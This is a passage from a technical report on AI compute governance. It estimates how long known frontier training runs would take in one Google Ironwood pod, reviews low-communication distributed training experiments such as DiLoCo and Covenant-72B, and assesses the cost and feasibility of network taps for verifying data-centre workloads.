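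To check this method, Epoch hid the true compute of known models one at a time and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵. If an estimate is too low by a factor of 2.2, a run that appears to need 60 days in one pod would need more than four months.

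Epoch estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware used and the length of training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, according to leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs for 90 to 100 days. Epoch researcher Josh You told Transformer that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. By that measure, OpenAI's whole GPT-4 cluster was about two-fifths as fast as one Ironwood pod.

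Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 conflict. Its list puts the model at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and marks the figure as low-precision. But in a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimated that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that implies 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The higher range is more credible, because Epoch based the number of chips partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and considered this evidence better than anything it had on the model's FLOP. It is unclear how one Arizona cluster fits with Tootoonchian's account of several. OpenAI may have used other sites besides Goodyear, or the clusters he described may have been close together.

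OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), but the essay gives no total. A figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 is attributed to Epoch, and this is slightly higher than the list's figure for GPT-4.5. Both claims can be true only if the list's figure for GPT-4.5 is too low, which the evidence from Arizona also suggests.

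The largest estimates are for xAI's models. Epoch AI lists Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and marks the figure as high-precision. As of September 2026, Epoch's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run.

No public estimate of training compute had turned up by October 2026 for that year's closed frontier models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists ten items from 4 November to 3 December 2026, including a test of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on office work, but no title mentions the compute used to train either model. The titles in Epoch's *Data Insights*, which run to 18 November, don't mention it either. An estimate may exist elsewhere, but the public record of run sizes effectively stops with the models of 2025.

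### The runs in one Ironwood pod

The next table compares each run with one Ironwood pod with all its chips working at 40% utilisation, as in the earlier calculations. The last row is a hypothetical run.

| Run | Training compute, FLOP | Basis | Days in BF16 | Days in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | parameters and tokens | 4–5 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | estimate | 29 | 14 |
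| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | disclosed | 52 | 26 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | estimate, low-precision | 68 | 34 |
| GPT-4.5, Epoch's list | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | estimate, low-precision | 87 | 44 |
| GPT-4.5, from cluster size | 1.2–5.6 × 10²⁶ | estimated chips and days | 167–767 | 84–384 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | estimate, speculative | 204 | 102 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | estimate | 625 | 313 |
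| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | estimate | 679 | 340 |
| Hypothetical run | 10²⁷ | none | about 1,360 | about 680 |

Training GPT-5 on the pod would take about 90 days in BF16 if the figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is right. Grok 4 would take nearly two years, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP nearly four.

Of the 25 models with a compute figure on Epoch's list, 23 fall within the pod's 90-day capacity. Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 exceed it. GPT-4.5 probably does too, given the evidence on its cluster, which would leave 22 within capacity. Cankaya's warning that a frontier run could fit in one TPU pod was therefore reasonable for most large models up to mid-2025, but not for the largest.

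The answer also depends on whether "frontier" refers to compute or to ability. Epoch's essay on GPT-5 noted that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Three times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under what an Ironwood pod can do in 90 days. By that account, one pod could have trained most of the best models of the period, though not the ones that used the most compute.

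An operator could also run the pod for longer. Epoch AI judged that training runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic, a stricter limit than the 14 to 15 months that growth in pod speed alone implied. In nine months, an Ironwood pod can do 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16 or 4.0 × 10²⁶ in FP8. That would be enough to train Claude Opus 4 in either format, but neither of the Grok models.

### Pretraining and the rest of the run

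The totals in the table do not all cover the same stages of training. Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 covers pretraining, as does a total calculated from parameters and training tokens. Epoch's "training compute" covers a model's whole final run, including the stages after pretraining but not earlier experiments.

For older models, pretraining compute is nearly equal to total training compute, since developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. That changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. When xAI announced Grok 4, it described reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining. If half of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to reinforcement learning, pretraining alone would take an Ironwood pod about 340 days in BF16, which is still longer than nine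 months. In FP8, it would take less than six months.

Epoch estimated that new post-training methods can match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training achieves what previously took $200 million of pretraining. Epoch warned that the exact factor rests on limited data and varies with the test. If the estimate is even approximately right, an operator with one pod could match a model that originally needed several.

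However, Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, because developers were increasing post-training compute so quickly that tripling it would soon cost almost as much as tripling the whole budget. Epoch also noted that when a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it isn't clear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used for the larger. An operator might train only the smaller model in one pod, although the larger one had needed many pods elsewhere.

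### One site instead of one pod

A single site can handle far larger runs than a single pod. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. That equals about 70 Ironwood pods. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 20 days and a run the size of Grok 4's in about 10.

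SpaceXAI is unlikely to give a single run all of Colossus 2 for long, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would not need the whole site. You estimated that such a run would need at least 200,000 GPUs. If these were H100s, together they would be about as fast as nine Ironwood pods and would finish the run in roughly five months at 16-bit precision. Colossus 2 could match that with less than a seventh of its capacity.

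Some large training runs have stayed at one site, as the records of Llama 3.1 405B and PaLM 2 show. However, Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra at several sites, and GPT-4.5 needed more than the largest cluster OpenAI could get. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* also counts Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models trained across multiple clusters. A monitor watching links between sites could have seen gradients from the training of Gemini 1.0 Ultra but none from that of Llama 3.1.

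Every known training run would fit in the largest site of 2026, so an operator with access to a site that size does not need to send gradients over long-distance links, although an operator with several smaller sites might.

### Choice and necessity

A training run that used many pods did not necessarily need them. Google could have trained Gemma's 2-billion-parameter model in one v5e pod in twice the time. By contrast, at Epoch's estimate of its compute, Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have taken about three and a half years in one v4 pod, and Google would have needed about 15 pods to finish in 90 days. A single Ironwood pod would finish the same run in 68 days.

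Companies have good reasons to add pods even when one would be enough. OpenAI was under heavy pressure to release GPT-5, because users and investors had expected a model of that name as early as November 2023 and Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Epoch argued that this pressure stopped OpenAI from post-training a larger model. A slow run in one pod would likewise have delayed the release.

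Yet companies also have reasons to keep runs small. Transformer concluded that a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have used about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which You thought "would be pretty irresponsible". The company needs those chips to serve customers and run experiments. The recorded run sizes therefore reflect commercial budgets as well as technical limits, and a government that prioritized one project over all others could choose a larger run.

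The public record may also be unrepresentative. Epoch's list has no compute figure for eight of its 33 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models had also passed 10²⁵ FLOP. The list covers only models that developers have announced, so it would omit a model that an operator trained in one pod and kept secret.

### How fast pods, runs and data centres grow

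Google's Ironwood pod has five times the peak speed of its v5p pod, an increase by a factor of 2.3 a year. Frontier training compute has grown much faster.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Peak BF16 speed of Google's largest pod | 2023–2025 | 2.3× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity | 2023–2025 | about 4× |
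| Frontier training compute | since 2020 | 5× |
| Largest known data centre (planned growth) | November 2026 to January 2028 | 2.2× |

The growth rates for chip sales and training compute are Epoch AI's, with a 90% interval for training compute of fourfold to sixfold growth a year. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's total capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. The last row compares only two sites, Colossus 2 and Meta's unfinished Hyperion data centre, which Epoch expects to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

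Google's 2025 Ironwood pod would need nearly two years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in BF16. At the trend rate, training compute grows 25-fold in two years, almost five times as much as the compute in Google's pods grew. If both rates continued, a 2027 frontier run would take the best 2027 pod about nine years.

However, part of the growth in training compute comes from longer runs, and an operator with one pod can also run it for longer. Training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If utilisation stays the same, the total speed of the hardware used for a frontier run therefore only has to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year to account for the rest. That is still well above the factor of 2.3 for a pod, so the number of pods in a typical frontier run would grow by more than half each year. Epoch expected training times to reach the nine-month limit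 around 2027. Developers would then have to add chips faster, partly by using more clusters, or accept slower growth in compute.

The trend is also less certain than the table suggests. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and more than a year later it was still the largest run that Epoch AI knew of. Developers may have slowed down, or they may have done larger runs without disclosing enough for an estimate. Grok 3 was the first notable model above 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, and Epoch extrapolated from its data that there would be about 30 by the start of 2027.

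For a rule with a fixed limit, the growth of pods matters more than that of frontier runs. Over two generations, Google's pods cut the time for a run the size of Llama 3.1's from years to weeks. A later pod five times faster still would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 26 days and one of 10²⁷ in under nine months. A cap at either level would then forbid runs that fit inside one pod, even if the leading companies were training on dozens.

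## Experiments: how much data must pass between pods during training

When a training run spans several pods, either activations (as with Gopher) or gradients (as with PaLM and Gemini) cross the slower network between them. The training text is tiny by comparison. A batch of 16 million tokens takes about 64 megabytes at four bytes per token.

### Gradients between two pods

Suppose two pods train a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1, and each processes half of every batch. At the end of a step, each pod has one gradient per parameter. At two bytes per gradient in BF16, each pod's gradients total 810 gigabytes, or about 6.5 terabits.

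Pods usually average their gradients with a ring all-reduce. Each pod passes pieces of its gradients to the next pod in the ring, which adds its own and passes on the sum. With n pods, each one sends

2(n − 1)/n × size of the gradients

in every step. For two pods the factor is 1, so if a step takes six seconds, each pod sends about 1.1 terabits per second (Tbps) and receives as much. For eight pods the factor is 1.75, and each pod sends 1.9 Tbps if the step time stays the same.

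The six-second step is an assumption, about the time Meta's 16,384 H100s would need to process a batch of 16 million tokens at 40% utilisation. Two Ironwood pods would finish the same batch in 2.3 seconds, which raises each pod's rate to 2.8 Tbps. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev et al., 2025) estimates a much longer step of 26.9 seconds for the first stage of Llama's pretraining. With that step time, each pod would send only 0.24 Tbps.

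None of these rates is a serious obstacle inside a data centre. An Ironwood pod's links to the data-centre network can carry 12.5 gigabytes per second for each chip, or about 920 Tbps in total, so the gradients would use roughly 0.1% of that capacity. A terabit per second is much harder to get between distant sites, and most of the research below began with that problem.

Splitting the layers between the two pods would not reduce traffic much. If the model represents each token with 16,384 numbers, the pods must send about 520 gigabytes of activations forward and the same amount back for a batch of 16 million tokens, or 0.7 Tbps in each direction. The methods below would not reduce this traffic, because they apply only to data parallelism.

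### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, adapted an older idea from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and rarely communicate. DiLoCo is short for Distributed Low-Communication. Researchers call its groups of chips workers, replicas, learners or peers. A group can be one pod or a cluster of many pods, but it must hold a complete copy of the model. Training goes in rounds:

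1. Every group starts with the same weights.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, using an ordinary optimiser, and exchanges nothing with the other groups.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result has one number per parameter, like a gradient.
4. The groups average these differences.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser applies the average to the starting weights. Every group copies the result and begins the next round.

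For example, suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and after H steps it is 0.90 in one group and 0.94 in the other. The differences from the starting value are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, so it continues part of the change from earlier rounds and may move the weight further.

In the two-pod example, synchronising every 100 steps means sending 810 gigabytes every ten minutes instead of every six seconds. Average traffic falls a hundredfold, to about 11 gigabits per second (Gbps).

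The peak data rate doesn't fall with the average, however, because in the original method the groups stop training while they exchange all their differences at once. Over an 11 Gbps link, the exchange would take ten minutes, and the pods would be idle half the time. To keep idle time to 5%, the operator would need a link of about 205 Gbps.

### The cost of training apart

While groups train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging them may not recover everything each group learned. Researchers measure the damage by the model's loss (its error in predicting unseen text) or by perplexity, which is calculated from the loss; lower is better for both.

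In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters in eight groups that synchronised every 500 steps. It reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same amount of data and compute. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. They tuned the outer optimiser but left the inner optimiser's settings unchanged, so the data-parallel model may have been a weak baseline.

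Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for data parallelism and DiLoCo, and trained both on the same number of tokens. DiLoCo synchronised every 30 steps. The table gives the loss with data parallelism and how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below it.

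| Parameters | Data parallelism | DiLoCo, 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Training with more groups raised the loss, but the penalty shrank as the models grew. The eight-group run's loss was 1.1% higher than with data parallelism, which is not trivial. Under data parallelism, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters lowered the loss by 5.4% and took 3.4 times the compute. At that rate, the eight-group run would need about a quarter more compute to match data parallelism, and the four-group run about 6% more (own arithmetic).

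Charles and colleagues then used trends from the smaller models to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. They reported that DiLoCo beat data parallelism at both sizes, as they had predicted for two groups.

Part of this success evidently comes from the outer optimiser itself and is unrelated to saving traffic. DiLoCo with a single group, which has no other group to communicate with, beat data parallelism at every model size tested. A developer could therefore use the outer optimiser inside one pod. Splitting the 2.4-billion-parameter run into eight groups raised the loss by 1.5% compared with the single-group version.

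### Spreading out the exchanges

In Streaming DiLoCo, the groups synchronise one fragment of the model at a time instead of all at once, which removes the burst. They keep training while a fragment is in transit, and they send each difference in 4 bits instead of 16 or 32.

Douillard and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model in two groups that synchronised every 100 steps. Over 250 billion tokens, the groups exchanged 11 terabytes, compared with 4,418 terabytes for data parallelism, and both methods reached a loss of 2.45. With four groups, the loss was 2.47. The researchers estimated that training over a 1 Gbps link would take 8.75 hours with their method and 1,097 hours with data parallelism. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, reached a loss of 2.26, compared with 2.25 for data parallelism.

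They also simulated much larger runs. With a 4 Gbps link, the groups training DeepSeek-V3 would spend nearly all their time computing, while data parallelism would need about 1 Tbps to do the same. This model is a hard case because the groups must synchronise all 671 billion parameters, although each token uses only a small share of them. The simulation covers only the bandwidth between data centres, so it can't show how good the model would be.

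DiLoCo also needs more memory than data parallelism, because each group keeps the starting weights and the outer optimiser's records. Douillard and colleagues put the increase at two-thirds. With streaming, most of the extra data can stay in the host computers' memory, so the accelerators need only about 2% more memory for a model with 100 billion parameters.

Not every part of the method works on its own. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a training run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that overlapped communication with training but did not use the fragments. The loss spiked whenever the groups merged their weights, and training broke down after about 900 steps. With the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper, it broke down after about 500 steps.

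### Google's test across the United States

Even with streaming, a slow or broken group delays all the others, as *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* also notes. The method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) was designed to remove this weakness. Google mainly wanted to keep very large runs going through hardware failures, but the method also saved bandwidth.

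In this version the groups never wait for one another. At every step, each group sends one of 24 fragments to a central program on ordinary processors. The program combines whatever has arrived in time, gives more weight to groups that have processed more tokens, and sends the updated fragment back. Each group exchanges a given fragment once every 24 steps.

The team trained models with up to 9 billion parameters in eight groups. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 with data parallelism, and 58.8 on image tests, against 58.7. After further training for use as an assistant, the Decoupled DiLoCo model did much better than the data-parallel one at school mathematics and somewhat worse on a test of knowledge. The team also cites a contrary result by Acker and colleagues, whose version of DiLoCo fell behind data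 parallelism in pretraining and didn't recover afterwards.

The team simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres to find the bandwidth needed for chips to spend 95% of their time computing. Data parallelism needed 198 Gbps, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gbps with 16-bit numbers or 0.84 Gbps with 4-bit numbers. Using fewer than 4 bits made the model much worse. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit differences raised the loss by 0.09%, and 2-bit differences raised it by 32%.

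The team also used the system to train a 12-billion-parameter model over real long-distance links between eight groups in the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. The links carried 2 to 5 Gbps, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo*, DeepMind's announcement of the work (Douillard, 2026). Training went about as fast as with all eight groups in one data centre, while data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team called this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

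Douillard described the system as practical for "production-level" pretraining. The published evidence is weaker than this claim, because the team used on the order of a thousand real chips and only simulated the runs with over a million.

### Covenant-72B

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) went further in both model size and compute, training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs could join as a peer. A blockchain system rewarded the peers, and a validator checked each contribution before the others used it. Up to 20 peers contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9.

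The peers synchronised every 30 steps and compressed their differences heavily. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a peer sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position. Compared with sending all 4,096 in 32 bits, this saves a factor of

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

Each peer recorded what it had left out and added it to the next round's differences. This may be why 2-bit values worked here but not in Google's test.

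Each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the peers spent 94.5% of the time computing. Lidin and colleagues reported connection speeds of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. One peer's update is still about 2 gigabytes after compression, so downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. The limits may apply to each GPU instead of each peer.

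The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 against Llama 2's 84.3. Llama 2 had seen nearly twice as many tokens, and the researchers acknowledged that the comparison was uncontrolled because the data and methods differed. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so a model that matches it would still be far less capable than a frontier model of 2026.

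### How far the experiments are from frontier scale

For each project, the table takes the run that used the most training compute and compares it with Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute figures are estimated from parameter and token counts. Some quality results come from smaller models, as marked. Google's 12-billion-parameter run is missing because the paper does not give its token count.

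| Project | Largest run by compute | Groups | Reduction in traffic | Quality against data parallelism | Llama 3.1's compute is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 400 million parameters | 8 | 500× | slightly better (150 million) | about 57,000× |
| Scaling laws | 10 billion | 2 | over 100× | better; 1.1% higher loss with 8 groups (2.4 billion) | about 3,200× |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 4 billion | 2 | about 400× | 0.4% higher loss | about 19,000× |
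| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 8 | 60× to 240×, simulated | about equal | about 1,300× |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | up to 20 | 146× per exchange, one exchange in 30 steps | no controlled comparison | about 80× |

Covenant-72B comes closest to frontier scale, but one Ironwood pod could repeat the run in about 16 hours at 40% utilisation. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took roughly a thousand times as much training compute. The controlled comparisons stop at 10 billion parameters, so the evidence on model quality is weakest for frontier models, which matter most to a monitor.

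DiLoCo's disadvantage shrank as models grew, which gives some reason to expect that the methods would work on larger models. If they did, the traffic in the two-pod example would fall as follows. The last row uses Covenant-72B's compression.

| Method | Each pod sends | How often | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, BF16 | 810 GB | every 6 seconds | 1,080 Gbps |
| DiLoCo, every 100 steps, BF16 | 810 GB | every 10 minutes | 11 Gbps |
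| The same with 4-bit numbers | 203 GB | every 10 minutes | 2.7 Gbps |
| Covenant-72B's method, every 30 steps | 11 GB | every 3 minutes | 0.5 Gbps |

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among machines than pretraining. Many machines can generate answers, while a smaller number of others update the weights using the answers' scores.

The machines that generate answers don't exchange gradients. Each copy of the model works alone, and a copy with 405 billion parameters takes up only about 6% of the memory in a GB200 rack. The copies send answers and scores to the machines that update the weights, and occasionally receive new weights. A generating machine can keep using slightly old weights while the new ones arrive, but answers from a badly outdated model are less useful for training.

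As a rough example, 100,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each take up 4 gigabytes at four bytes per token. The new weights are much larger, at 810 gigabytes in BF16. Sending them to another pod would take about 11 Gbps if the developer refreshed them every ten minutes, the same as DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps, and 1.8 Gbps if the developer refreshed them every hour. This argument rests on the structure of reinforcement learning and not on experiments, since the DiLoCo and Covenant-72B experiments spread only pretraining over distant groups.

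The machines that update the weights still exchange gradients, but they can all be in one pod. A developer could therefore pretrain a model and make all later weight updates in one Ironwood pod, while generating answers on other pods. The run would use many pods without passing gradients between them.

This makes it less important whether an "entire run" fits in one pod. The earlier calculation assumed that the same pod ran every stage. If other pods generate the answers, the first pod can spend most of its time on pretraining. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute, monitoring built around pretraining traffic covers less of how developers make a model.

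### Heavy traffic as a sign of training

The experiments show that training models of up to 72 billion parameters does not require heavy traffic between groups of chips. A monitor who sees little traffic on a link therefore can't rule out training on both sides of it. No public experiment has tested whether a frontier model trained with so little traffic would perform as well. Google still used synchronous data parallelism between pods to train Gemini 2.5, even though its own researchers had developed DiLoCo. The experiments also don't show whether heavy traffic is good evidence of training, because none of them measured traffic from other workloads.

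Traffic between pods can also be heavy even when the links between groups carry little data. At 40% utilisation, a run of Grok 4's estimated size would need about eight Ironwood pods to finish in 90 days, the same as the number of groups in Google's experiments. The same run would need about 1,000 GB200 racks, and no experiment here used close to that many groups. Covenant-72B's peers could be as small as one eight-GPU server, but no round had more than 20 of them. A developer would therefore probably combine the racks into a few large groups. The racks within each group would still exchange full gradients at every step over the scale-out network, so only the links between groups would carry little data.

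Even at a low rate, the pods would send a large total volume of data, which matters for proposals to cap the bandwidth between them. Llama 3.1 405B's training would take 68 days at six seconds per step. Over that time, each of the two pods would send roughly 2 petabytes at 2.7 Gbps, or 360 terabytes with Covenant-72B's compression. The smaller figure is still more than 400 times the size of the finished model.

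## Engineering studies: what network taps can see at each level

Traffic between chips helps a monitor only if a tap can capture it at a reasonable cost and without slowing the network. In the April 2026 note on taps, Cankaya went through a data centre's networks from the outer edge inwards and estimated what a tap could capture at each level and how much it would cost. The cost estimates cover only parts and leave out the guards, cameras and inspections that would stop an operator from running a cable around a tap.

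An active tap receives traffic, processes it and sends it on. A passive tap uses a glass splitter to divert a little of the light from a fibre, while the rest continues to its destination. The percentages in the table are shares of the data centre's total cost, including the accelerators.

| Level | Traffic a tap sees | Method | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | users' requests, answers, files, operators' commands | active, full capture | under 0.01% |
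| Storage links | training data, models being loaded, checkpoints | passive, hashes of everything | 0.3–0.5% or 0.6–0.75% |
| Links between pods or scalable units | mainly gradients | passive, random sampling | about 0.2% |
| Optical links inside a scalable unit | also activations from models split across servers | passive, random sampling, often with new optical parts | up to 1.5% |
| Copper links | exchanges within a server or rack | changes to the makers' hardware | no estimate |

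### The edge of the data centre

Cankaya based the edge estimate on a scalable unit of 256 H100 or H200 GPUs that serves a language model to customers. The unit would produce 385,000 tokens a second at the speeds DeepSeek has published for its service. Each token takes about 250 bytes, including the formatting data around it, so the unit would send out 0.77 gigabits per second (Gbps). A site with 200,000 GPUs would send out about 600 Gbps.

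Real edge traffic also includes file transfers, diagnostics and remote sessions, and Cankaya had no data on how much these add. The cost estimate therefore allows for 100 times as much traffic, or 60 terabits per second (Tbps). For that, a verifier would need about 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can configure for one fixed task) at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, a site of this size, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add just under 0.01% to the cost.

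Customers would hardly notice an active tap at the edge. A language model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, so a tap can hold traffic briefly and release it on a fixed schedule. It can also standardise the parts of a message that carry no content. Both measures reduce what an operator could hide in ordinary traffic. According to Cankaya, the German stock exchange already uses 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt to timestamp and record trading traffic.

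Encryption is usually manageable. Operators often decrypt customers' traffic before it reaches the data centre, and when they don't, they can keep the keys and supply them to the verification facility later. This doesn't work if the hardware hides the keys even from the operator. Nvidia is moving toward such hardware, but Google's TPUs do not encrypt the links between chips.

### Storage links

Keeping a full copy of the traffic on the storage network would take at least as much storage as the data centre itself has. Cankaya therefore proposed that the tap keep only hashes and timestamps, while the prover keeps the data.

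Storage traffic comes in bursts. DeepSeek's file system, which Cankaya used as a guide, averages about 3 gigabytes per second and peaks at about 40. Several scalable units can therefore share one set of hashing hardware, as long as the prover does not let them all peak at once.

The note puts the cost of these taps at 0.3–0.5% of the data centre's cost in the body, but at 0.6–0.75% in the appendix. The itemised costs in the appendix support the lower range. For a scalable unit worth about $12 million, hashing costs $15,000–30,000 and optical parts cost $20,000–30,000, or 0.3–0.5% in total (own arithmetic). The higher range fits if it also includes about $40,000 for replacing transceivers, although the appendix lists that as an extra cost for units whose fibres are unsuitable.

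Some operators have already made storage traffic easy to isolate. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s with physically separate networks for training and storage. Each server has eight ports for traffic between GPUs and two for storage. The operator separated the networks to keep large checkpoints from delaying the exchange of gradients, but a verifier could also use this layout to identify which cables to tap. Other data centres run storage and management traffic through shared switches, so a verifier there has more paths to check.

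### Links between pods

In Cankaya's example, each scalable unit of 256 GPUs has 256 links of 400 Gbps to the rest of the cluster. Together they can carry 204.8 Tbps, counting both directions. A verifier could not store data at that rate, and tapping only some of the links would miss the traffic on the others.

Cankaya proposes putting a passive splitter on every link and sending all the diverted light to an optical switch. The switch connects one randomly chosen link at a time to an FPGA. Recording 0.01% of the traffic means processing about 20 Gbps, which one FPGA can do. The parts would cost about $25,000 per scalable unit, or 0.2% of the unit's price.

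Such a sparse sample can still be useful because a block of gradients or activations is practically unique to the computation that produced it. Cankaya proposed that the prover label each transfer with its job, layer and training step, so that the verifier knows which calculation to repeat. The labels add almost no traffic.

TPU pods have fewer outside links per chip. At 920 Tbps in total, an Ironwood pod would need about 2,300 links of 400 Gbps, compared with 9,216 for the same number of GPUs in Cankaya's example (own arithmetic). Tapping the pod's links would take less equipment but capture less of a training run.

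### Why the inside of a pod is hard to tap

Optical links work with a limited light budget. The laser sends out a certain amount of light, and fibre, connectors and any splitter each lose some of it. If too little arrives, the link fails. Engineers measure these losses in decibels (dB) and add them up. A splitter that diverts a fraction f of the light costs the working link

loss = −10 × log₁₀(1 − f) dB,

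plus up to about 0.3 dB for imperfections and splices. Diverting 10% costs about 0.5 dB, and diverting 5% costs about 0.2 dB.

Diverting a smaller share of the light is safer for the working link but gives the tap a weaker signal. Cankaya calculated that, with 10% diverted on a common type of 400 Gbps link, the signal reaching a good ordinary receiver would be between 0.3 dB too weak and 2.7 dB stronger than needed, depending on the laser. The next generation of links, at twice the signalling rate, would probably need an amplifier. Cankaya also cited measurements from Meta's data centres, where some links already receive far less light than others. Even a loss of 0.5 dB would measurably increase failures across a large site, and a brief interruption on one link can disrupt a whole training job.

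Short links inside Nvidia-based scalable units often use multimode fibre, which has a wide core and works with cheaper lasers. Cankaya found passive taps feasible on these links only with 5% splitters and direct cabling, and no suitable amplifier exists. Single-mode fibre, which has a narrow core, can better tolerate the signal loss from a tap. Installing it from the start would add about 0.1% to the data centre's cost, while replacing the optics later would add about 1%. The industry is already moving to single-mode fibre for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

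In Google's pods, copper connects the 64 chips within each cube and optical links connect the cubes, so a training run that fills the pod constantly sends traffic over fibre. But Google sends light in both directions through the same fibre at the same wavelength, and the devices that separate the two directions at each end, called circulators, lose some of the light. Google's optical circuit switches use up much of the remaining loss that the link can tolerate, which leaves little for a splitter.

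A verifier could ask Google to install one-way optics instead, but the pod would then need twice as many optical switches. Cankaya thought faster transceivers might solve this by carrying the same traffic over fewer fibres.

Splitters don't work on copper, so a tap has to read the electrical signal and send it on, which is difficult at the speeds of current links. Cankaya considered two approaches. The chip maker could redesign its switches to copy a sample of their traffic to a separate output, which would add no delay but would depend entirely on that company. Alternatively, engineers could insert a signal repeater with a monitoring output into each cable. Current repeaters add about 60 nanoseconds of delay each time the signal passes through one, and their makers would have to add the monitoring output. Cankaya expected either approach to take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

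### How a tap turns traffic into evidence

A tap's record has to convince a verifier without revealing the prover's data. Cankaya's working paper of June 2026 traces the process for a single request to a model:

1. The request and the model's answer cross the tap. The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets without interpreting their contents.
2. The hash travels to the verifier over a fibre with a splitter, which gives the prover an identical copy. The prover computes the same hash independently and can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
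3. Both parties store the hash and the time at which they received it.
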